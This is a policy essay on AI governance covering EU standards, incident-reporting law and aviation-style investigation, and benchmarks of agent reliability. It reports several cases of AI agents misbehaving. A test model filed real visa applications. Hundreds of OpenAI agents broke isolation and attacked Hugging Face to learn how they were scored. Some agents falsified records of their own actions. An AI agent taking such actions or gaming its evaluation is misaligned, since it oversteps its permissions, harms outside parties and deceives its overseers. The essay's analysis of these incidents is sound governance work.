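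Capture is the objection with the most evidence. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses technology companies of writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. The group counted 143 members of the joint standards committee, 55% of them from companies or consultancies, as Kroet reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). When the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them, even though its officials attend the meetings.

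A majority from industry doesn't prove that the standards are weak, but the committee is settling normative questions as well as engineering ones. *Standardised bias?* objects that the Act "outsources many of its difficult normative questions", including how much bias in a system is too much, to unelected bodies. The Commission answers that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that the European Parliament and national governments can object afterwards. But it also says it can't interfere with technical content that satisfies the law, and where the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, a wide range of content will satisfy it.

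The Commission could preside over the drafting of standards where rights are at stake, as experts propose in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Industry bodies would keep writing the purely technical standards, which they do well. The Commission would need many more than seven people to do this. A cheaper first step is to publish who sits on the committee and who pays them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness on 27 November. Most of the standards are still drafts, and outsiders can still influence them.

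## The case for incident reporting and investigation

A regulator can set requirements only for failures that somebody has thought of. In a 2026 test, Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them. An inspector could have read the whole test plan without anticipating this failure.

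Supporters of incident reporting expect some failures to get past every test, standard and inspection. They want companies to report failures and near misses, investigators to explain the serious ones, and everyone who uses similar systems to hear what went wrong.

Sharing incident reports matters because one company rarely sees enough incidents to notice a problem. Suppose 1,000 companies each give an agent 1,000 jobs a year, and once in 10,000 jobs the agent tries to delete live records. A backup prevents permanent data loss 99 times out of 100. About 900 of the companies will see no attempt all year, and only about five will see more than one. Together they can expect about 100 attempts and one permanent loss. If they share reports, they have about 100 chances to notice the problem before anyone permanently loses data.

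### The resilience argument

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society can't rely only on training models to behave well or on keeping them away from dangerous people. They want a broad set of defences, and they think resilience, the most neglected of these today, must become central.

Resilience here means the ability to limit damage, recover from it and adapt. Replit's changes after the database deletion made its users more resilient, although they did not make the model more likely to follow instructions. Incident reports help build resilience because they show which defences are needed. Without them, each company might add these defences only after a similar loss of its own.

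The argument is strongest for harm that people can undo. It is much weaker for a death or a catastrophe, where even one incident is too many. It also leaves open who pays for resilience. If a vendor sells a careless agent and tells customers to keep better backups, the customers bear that cost and the vendor has less reason to improve the agent. Incident reports help with this problem too, provided that they name the product and buyers can read them.

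### How aviation learns from near misses

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, recommends drawing on the experience of aviation and nuclear power. American aviation divides incident reporting and investigation among separate bodies.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports of near misses and gives the people who send them limited immunity. A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway may be the only person who knows, and without protection she would have good reason to keep quiet. Limiting the immunity also matters, because full immunity would let people escape punishment for reckless behaviour by confessing to it.

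The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It is separate from the regulator, so it can conclude that a bad rule or a lax inspection contributed to a crash. A regulator investigating the crash would be judging its own work. The board then makes recommendations and tracks whether anyone acts on them.

AI has some of the conditions that make incident reporting and investigation work. Many companies use the same model, just as many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a lesson from one customer's incident can help thousands of others. Software can also keep detailed records of what it did.

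AI lacks other conditions that help incident reporting work in aviation. Plane crashes are hard to overlook, but a landlord who gets wrong legal advice from a chatbot may never find out. Pilots value immunity because they could lose their licences. A shop assistant who notices a double refund has no licence to protect and probably doesn't know where to report the error. Aircraft designs also stay in service for years, whereas an AI investigation that took a year would explain the behaviour of a model that few people still used, although its findings about permissions, backups and test environments would stay useful for longer.

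*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices: the system's purpose, who reports to whom, which incidents count, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. These choices depend on one another. For example, compulsory reporting suits a crash, which a company can't easily hide, while voluntary, confidential reporting suits a near miss that only one person saw. An AI law that uses one form for both kinds of incident will probably collect one kind badly.

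### Crash reports and miles driven

Crash reporting for automated vehicles is the closest thing AI has to a working version of this system. Companies in the United States must report crashes involving these vehicles, and an operator such as Waymo knows how far its cars have driven. Analysts can therefore calculate crashes per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers, but they can't make a comparable calculation for most office software.

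Suppose a fleet has 20 injury crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.4 per million miles, and police records show one per million for human drivers. The fleet appears to be 60% safer. But if half of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, the true human rate is two per million, and the fleet is 80% safer. If instead the fleet drives only on easy streets where people crash half as often as the records suggest, it is 20% safer. A fair comparison has to match the roads, the conditions and the kind of crash, and critics and operators can reasonably disagree about how to do that.

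Death rates are harder to compare because deaths are much rarer. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to software tests. Fifty million miles without a death would be weak evidence that it was safer.

Individual reports are useful long before anyone knows the crash rate. If three reports describe cars hitting the same kind of gate, engineers can look for the cause and correct the software in every car through a recall.

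### What the public databases miss

The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are public collections of AI incidents of all kinds. Both depend on press reports. They are useful sources of examples, especially for a company that wants to know what has gone wrong with products like its own.

Press reports are a poor guide to how often AI fails. New York's chatbot became famous because journalists tested it, while an AI agent that refunds 100 customers twice will probably never make the news. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI is failing more, that more people are using it, or that more reporters are covering it. Press reports also seldom contain the logs or settings an engineer would need to find the cause of a failure.

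### California's reporting law

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

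The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may add to it later. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

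Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request. The office will instead publish an annual summary without names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the law has not yet produced any public evidence about AI failures.

The law also failed to cover the best-known AI incident of the year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

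*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law may not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same definition. Three kinds require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack may have involved such deception outside a test of that kind, but it is doubtful that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

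A reporting law is badly designed if it requires developers to judge whether a model was being deceptive or what an incident implies about catastrophe, because they often can't tell until somebody has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that expose a security failure. Because the report is only a few lines long, a wide definition would add little work for developers.

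California may adopt something similar. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), in which he asked for advice on extending the definition to a range of loss-of-control incidents. He also told officials to finish their criteria for independent verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months before the legal deadline. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the resulting recommendations would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom now plans another order so that agencies can start work on new AI rules before legislators pass them.

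Even a wider definition would leave out most AI products, because the law applies only to frontier developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on open models and agents too. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business operations. When an open model runs on a customer's computer, its developer may never learn that it failed, so the report has to come from the customer or someone the failure harmed.

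### Europe and Washington

Europe's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI won't apply until December 2027. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the European rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded to the visa applications by announcing on 9 October that AI companies must disclose incidents and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. A day later, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents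 during training.

Companies currently decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten missing measures, along with a power to stop dangerous systems and protection for whistleblowers.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

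Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. The AI industry has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate such incidents, so OpenAI invited an investigator of its own choosing.

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on 29 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the two sides settled on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they cooperated, and whether the test's design contributed. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but accepted free computing credits.

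The original plan was for a single two-day visit. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the limits of this sample, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, and they expanded and revised their report considerably. If they had been unable to return, the public would have received a less complete account and might not have known it.

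On 26 August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI released its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had not seen that report and did not check its claims.

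METR has also set out what a thorough investigation would require, which The Decoder summarises. At OpenAI it had some of this access:

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of one of the models, but not the main one, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity by their estimate |
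| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified part of the record of their own actions, although only on a small scale. Aviation investigators don't usually have to worry about this kind of tampering with flight recorders.

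The agreement also excluded the questions that matter most for accountability: whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach went, and how well the company responded. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and METR could state whether anything important was missing. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the report was good but hardly touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures".

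METR acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who depend on an invitation will always face this problem, but a public investigator with a legal right to enter would not. Such an investigator could also have asked what OpenAI knew in May, when the company first detected irregular activity.

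### Getting companies to report

Companies have obvious reasons to keep quiet about incidents. According to GovAI, the public learned about the 2026 incidents from voluntary disclosures, outside researchers, government testers and the companies that AI agents had broken into. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

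A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. The remedy is to require companies to monitor their systems and keep logs, and to have auditors check a sample of the logs for incidents that should have been reported.

Investigators can estimate how many incidents went unreported by comparing reports from several sources. Suppose a vendor reports 100 incidents and its customers report 60, of which 30 are the same. The vendor reported half of the incidents that customers did. If it reported half of all incidents, there were about 200, and 70 appear on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the conspicuous failures. This method works only if customers have somewhere to report incidents and each report includes the product and the date.

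Companies also keep quiet about incidents because of the cost of reporting them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company first send a simple notice, then add the details once it has the problem under control. Companies could cover less urgent events in periodic reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, lists how to sort incident information among the main decisions California still has to make. The study also calls for the state to ensure that it receives enough detail about serious cases.

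### Legal exposure

A company that reports an incident may give evidence to people who want to sue it. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack within four months of the company's disclosure. The suit may be justified, but it could make other companies less willing to disclose incidents.

SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but its reporting section gives no immunity. Aviation's limited immunity suggests a better compromise. Courts could exclude a prompt report as evidence of fault but still let victims obtain the logs and other records behind it, so victims would lose nothing they need to prove their case. A company would lose this protection if it reported late, left out important facts or had deliberately broken the rules.

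Confidentiality must have limits, though, because customers need to know about faults that could affect them, even if the customer that first finds a fault would prefer to stay anonymous. The authority could name the product and describe the fault and the fix without naming the customer that reported it.

### Counting uses as well as failures

Suppose one vendor reports 40 wrong refunds out of the 100,000 its agent handled, and another reports ten out of 5,000. The second agent fails five times as often (0.2% versus 0.04%), but a buyer who saw only the number of wrong refunds would think it was better.

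SB 53 doesn't require companies to report how much their AI systems are used. An authority could require them to report the number of jobs their agents complete each quarter, broken down by type of work, much as vehicle operators count miles. It would need to define a job carefully, because a company could improve its incident rate by splitting one refund into ten "jobs". It would also need to count jobs by agents that delete records separately from jobs by agents that only read them. Companies would probably object to revealing their sales, in which case the authority could publish the rates and keep the totals confidential.

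Incident rates would still be unreliable for products such as legal chatbots, whose users seldom notice mistakes. For these products, an inspector has to check a random sample of answers instead of waiting for complaints.

### Making someone act on the reports

Incident reports help only if someone acts on them. California's emergency office may pass reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But the reporting section doesn't require the office to investigate, and no one has to respond to what it finds. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have investigative powers and states to share reports with federal agencies and allied governments that can act on them. Some state laws restrict such sharing.

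New York's technology office could reject everything its auditors recommended. The law could make an investigator's recommendations harder to dismiss without making them binding. It could give each recipient 90 days to accept a recommendation or explain publicly why not, and the investigator could keep a public list of unresolved recommendations. A shop choosing a refund agent could then check whether the vendor had fixed the faults investigators found in its previous agent.

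## Does reliability rise with capability?

People who expect better models to solve the problem are assuming that reliability rises with capability. If each new model fails less often and less erratically, customers can wait for better models. If models become more capable but stay just as erratic, somebody has to measure and manage reliability separately, and shared tests, verifiers and insurers become more valuable.

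### Two agents that score 90%

Suppose one agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks, and a second has a one-in-ten chance of failing each time it attempts any task. If both attempt the same 100 tasks five times, the first will pass 90 tasks all five times, but the second will do so on only about 59, because 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The metric pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent passes on all *k* runs. The older and more common measure, pass@k, is the share it passes at least once in *k* runs. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, independently each time, it passes all *k* runs with probability *p*ᵏ and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging these probabilities over all the tasks gives pass^k and pass@k.

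The second agent's pass@5 is 99.999%, compared with 90% for the first, so a vendor who advertised pass@5 would make the erratic agent look better. Pass@5 is a fair measure when someone can try several times and keep the best result, as with code that comes with automatic tests. A refund agent gets one attempt per customer, so pass^k is a much better guide to how it will behave.

### Twelve measurements

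The most thorough attempt to answer the question is the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, who divide reliability into four parts and measure them in twelve ways:

| Part | Measurement | How the score works (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result each time | (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs passed, averaged over tasks |
| | Same mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between the mixes in two runs |
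| | Same order of actions | 1 minus the share of steps that would have to change to turn one run into another |
| | Same time and cost | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Broken tools | Success rate with the faults ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| | Changed data formats | The same ratio, with the new formats |
| | Reworded requests | The same ratio, with the new wording |
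| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a random success had a higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

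Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that passes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on each one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. Its discrimination score would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. For example, GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96 on a customer service test, but it broke a rule in about 6% of its runs, and a shop would want to know that first.

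### How the study worked

Rabanser and colleagues published the final version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in mid-2026. It covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The study tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that people usually get right but that require an AI to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative for a simulated customer, and passes if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

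The protocol calls for five runs of each task under identical conditions, then more runs under changed conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitate real users, with typos and abbreviations. The test software made 20% of tool calls go wrong, mostly with timeouts and server errors. It also changed formats, so that "14:00" might become "2:00 PM". After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

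### What improved and what didn't

On GAIA, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows that accuracy rose from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released eleven months later, while reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The newer model failed half as often, but it closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect reliability score. Princeton also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

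On τ-bench, reliability improved nearly as much as capability. It rose from 0.81 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 0.89 in its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. That closed about 40% of the distance to a perfect score, while failures fell by about half. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes. If they are right, a refund agent with a short list of permitted actions will benefit more from a better model than a research assistant that browses the web.

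Calibration improved most clearly. It rose from 0.73 to 0.89 between the two GPT models on τ-bench, and Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Older models were often very confident in wrong answers. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench, from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. There, the score for Google's cheaper Flash model fell from 0.77 to 0.57, close to guessing, between versions 2.5 and 3.5, even though its success rate rose from 46.7% to 79.2%. Users of the newer version therefore have much less indication of which answers to check.

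A model can get a good predictability score largely because it is accurate. GPT-5.5's Brier score on τ-bench is 0.844, but it would have scored 0.837 by reporting its average success rate, 79.5%, as its confidence on every task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78 on GAIA and would have scored 0.82 by reporting 76% confidence on every task.

Models have become much better at following rules. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, ten times as often as GPT-5.5, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The most common violation among all the models, and the one a shop would worry about most, was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

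Rewording a request can still make an agent fail, though less often than it did. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its successes when GPT-4o rewrote the questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%. The losses were smaller on τ-bench, probably because an agent that slightly misreads a request there has few wrong actions available.

Consistency improved least. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they can do a task in more ways.

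### A consistency score that rewards steady failure

The finding on consistency depends heavily on how the study scores repeated passes and failures. In the February 2026 preprint, a task's score was 1 minus the ratio of the variance between runs to the largest variance possible at that success rate. Pass-or-fail results always have that largest variance, so the ratio was 1 for any task with mixed results. The usual correction for small samples then multiplied the variance by *K*/(*K* − 1), or 1.25 for five runs, which gave these tasks a score of 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. The software raised this to zero, so an agent that passed four runs out of five got the same score as one that passed three.

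*New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported in February that agents' outcome consistency ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. Four readers noticed a mistake in the formula. The corrected version, (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of attempts that pass, gives 0.36 for four passes in five and 0.04 for three. The corrected averages run from 0.55 to 0.87, so the original figures make agents look more erratic than they are.

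The corrected formula also gives a perfect consistency score for failing every time. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent that gets only 12.9% of the questions right scores 0.84 on outcome consistency, while GPT-5.5 gets 62.8% right and scores 0.60. A model that can do almost nothing has few chances to be inconsistent. As it improves, it starts to pass some hard tasks some of the time, so its consistency can drop before it rises again.

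A test that marked answers right or wrong would have caught the errors of New York's chatbot. An appendix to the study argues instead that low outcome consistency would have exposed the chatbot before launch. But all ten journalists who tested it on housing vouchers got a wrong answer, which is a perfect consistency score of 1 when answers are marked pass or fail.

Pass^k avoids this because only repeated success counts. The tracker doesn't list it for each model, but simple arithmetic recovers it for τ-bench. The published figures fit three runs per task, not the five in the protocol: GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 passes in 78 runs, and no whole number of passes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs, a task scores 1 if the results agree and 1/9 if they don't. GPT-5.5's consistency of 0.829 therefore means that five of the 26 tasks had mixed results. Since it passed 62 runs in total,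 it must have passed either 18 or 19 tasks all three times. The same method works for other models:

| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 12 to 15 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
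| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 18 or 19 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 18 or 19 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 score almost the same on outcome consistency, but pass^3, the share of tasks an agent completes in all three of three attempts, rose from about one in 13 to seven in ten. This supports the market argument, because customers who want an agent to succeed every time benefited greatly from two years of better models.

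The table also shows that GPT-5.5's failures, though fewer, are more often erratic. GPT-5.2 failed at least once on 13 or 14 tasks, six of which had mixed results. GPT-5.5 failed at least once on only seven or eight, but five of those had mixed results. The drop came mostly from tasks that the model had always failed. This moves GPT-5.5 closer to the second of the two agents that score 90%, the one that needs checking everywhere. With only 26 tasks, two or three different results would change this pattern, so it needs confirming on a larger test.

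### Weak points in the method

The study used only two tests, a small sample of what people ask agents to do, and only one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and a better one could make the same model steadier. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test more advanced scaffolds such as Claude Code.

The study's comparison may also be slightly unfair to newer models. Where possible, the study set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Users can't change the temperature on these models, so the study ran them at their makers' defaults. Some of their inconsistency could therefore come from randomness that the study switched off in the older models.

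Most models scored near 1 on handling broken tools, perhaps because they seldom had a fault to deal with. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a broken call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only 10.5% of faults remain after all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Since 20% of calls start with a fault, the agent would see a fault in about 2% of calls.

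Ordinary customers have few ways to gauge an agent's confidence other than asking it, because the companies that sell the best models don't reveal their internal workings. The safety scores are less trustworthy because they depend on the judgment of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it judged. Rabanser and colleagues want people to validate the scores.

The first version of the GAIA tests also had practical faults, which the final version fixes. Agents could open a file that contained the answers, and many found copies of the answers online. Missing software made them fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, which lowered their accuracy but made them look more consistent.

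Finally, two-thirds of the consistency score measures how an agent works, including which actions it takes, in what order, and how much time and money it uses. Whether an agent charges the card before or after checking the stock may matter to an auditor, but it won't matter to a customer who gets the right parcel. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be useful, for example in brainstorming, and let users of their framework leave these measurements out.

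### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

METR approaches the question by measuring the length of the tasks an agent can finish. It records how long a skilled person needs for each task in a set, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The curve gives the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

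In METR's March 2025 paper on long tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks that take 15 minutes. Late that year, METR estimated these task lengths at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The length had grown almost fivefold at 50% success but had less than doubled at 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse than Opus 4.5 at 50% but better at 80%, with 32 minutes, so the model that was more capable at 50% was the worse choice for someone who needed 80% success.

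Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on 289-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 27-minute tasks. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, it would have succeeded 80% of the time on 93-minute tasks (289 × log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5). It therefore failed short tasks much more often than it would have at a constant risk per minute.

The March 2025 paper found that over a longer period, since 2019, both measures had doubled about every seven months, which supports the view that reliability eventually rises with capability. The gap for Opus 4.5 may be partly noise, since METR's 95% interval for its task length at 50% success ran from under two hours to more than 20. These models are also a year old, and the gap may have narrowed since.

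An 80% success rate is still an average over many tasks, so it can't replace pass^k.

### Signs that reliability is catching up

Some 2026 results are more encouraging. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, ran 18 models on office tasks in seven business fields and graded 75,172 attempts. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reported a pass^5 of 52% for the best of them, GPT-5.5, which is poor for routine work. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* compared new models with their predecessors in the same family and found that 11 of 12 upgrades did better. If upgrades were as likely to hurt as to help, at least 11 of 12 would improve only about one time in 300.

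GPT-5.6 was the exception. In two-thirds of the cases where it did worse, it took an unnecessary action, such as opening a duplicate ticket, or wrote down a wrong value. It often did the difficult part correctly and then kept going. Toloka can't rule out that OpenAI changed something on its servers between the two rounds of testing, and Toloka also has an interest in persuading companies to test more. Even so, the result is a good reason for a shop to test a new version on its own refunds before switching, since an agent that keeps going after a correct refund might well issue another.

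Developers can also improve reliability without adding much capability. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 gained 12 points over Opus 4.6 on an index of factual knowledge, mainly because it made up fewer answers, not because it got more right. Conversely, *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* describes a model that led several rankings but had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Rabanser and colleagues think calibration and rule-following may have improved because developers trained for them, though only the developers know. If so, customers may get reliable agents sooner by asking developers for them than by waiting for more capable models.

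### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and its confidence is accurate if it reports 100% every time. Critics can therefore argue that studying reliability separately is pointless, because developers only have to keep raising accuracy.

Very high average accuracy guarantees high reliability. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its pass^k (the share of tasks it passes on all *k* runs) is at least 1 − *k*(1 − *a*), however its failures are distributed. At 90% accuracy, this guarantees only that the agent passes at least half its tasks on all five runs. At 99.9%, it guarantees at least 99.5%, so it makes little difference whether the agent fails the same tasks every time or different tasks on each run.

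Rabanser and colleagues answer in an appendix that the argument holds only when agents are nearly perfect, and that current agents are far from it. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. In the meantime, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how safely a company can use them. An agent can also do well on a test but badly when the same requests are reworded.

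The point about current agents is convincing, but the point about harder tests is much less so. A fixed job, such as handling a shop's refund requests, doesn't get harder when researchers write a harder test. Accuracy on that job can keep rising until the agent is reliable without separate work on reliability, as seems to have happened with the simple charts that Epoch AI handed over to a model. Researchers will always find tasks that agents do erratically, and companies will be tempted to assign those tasks to agents too, but they can choose not to.

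How far accuracy must rise depends on who checks the work. A programmer who reads an assistant's suggestions can tolerate quite a few bad ones, which helps explain why coding assistants became popular before they were reliable. Rabanser and colleagues think agents that act alone where mistakes are serious need reliability of at least 99.9%, and they don't think language models are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that a straight line through their own results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. That is a reasonable guess, and one familiar to engineers in other fields, but two tests on which the best agents still fail a fifth of the time can't confirm it.

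High accuracy also doesn't limit the damage from the failures that remain, so a shop would still want its payment software to cap refunds.

### The result that would settle it

The dispute mixes two questions that need different experiments. Customers mostly want to know whether new models will do a given job well enough to work unsupervised. Testers could find out by running each new generation of models on the same large set of real refund requests, reworded each time. If the share of requests that fail at least once in five runs kept falling tenfold every year or two, and got below one in 1,000, people who rely on better models would be right about refunds. They would be wrong if that share stalled at a few per cent while scores on harder tests kept rising.

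Researchers also want to know whether capability improves an agent's reliability directly or only makes it more accurate. To find out, they should compare models at the same accuracy by giving each one tasks hard enough that it passes 90% of the time. If newer models passed nearly 90% of their tasks on all five runs, or could predict which tasks they would fail, capability would be improving reliability directly. If the share passed on all five runs (pass^5) stayed near 59% and discrimination stayed near 0.5, the level of chance, companies would have to improve reliability through training, scaffolds and limits on what an agent may do.

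Nobody has published results from either experiment on the models now on sale. In November 2026 the Princeton tracker still covered the same 15 models, the newest from May, so it had no scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Until those scores exist, a company can reasonably expect a newer model to succeed at more of its work, but has little reason to expect a warning before the model fails.

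## Do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

A shop that buys a certified refund agent assumes that the agent will treat real customers about as well as it treated the simulated customers in testing. If that is usually true, certification can do much to make AI dependable. Otherwise, somebody has to keep checking the agent after release, which costs more and requires companies to share data that they normally keep to themselves.

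### Epic's sepsis model

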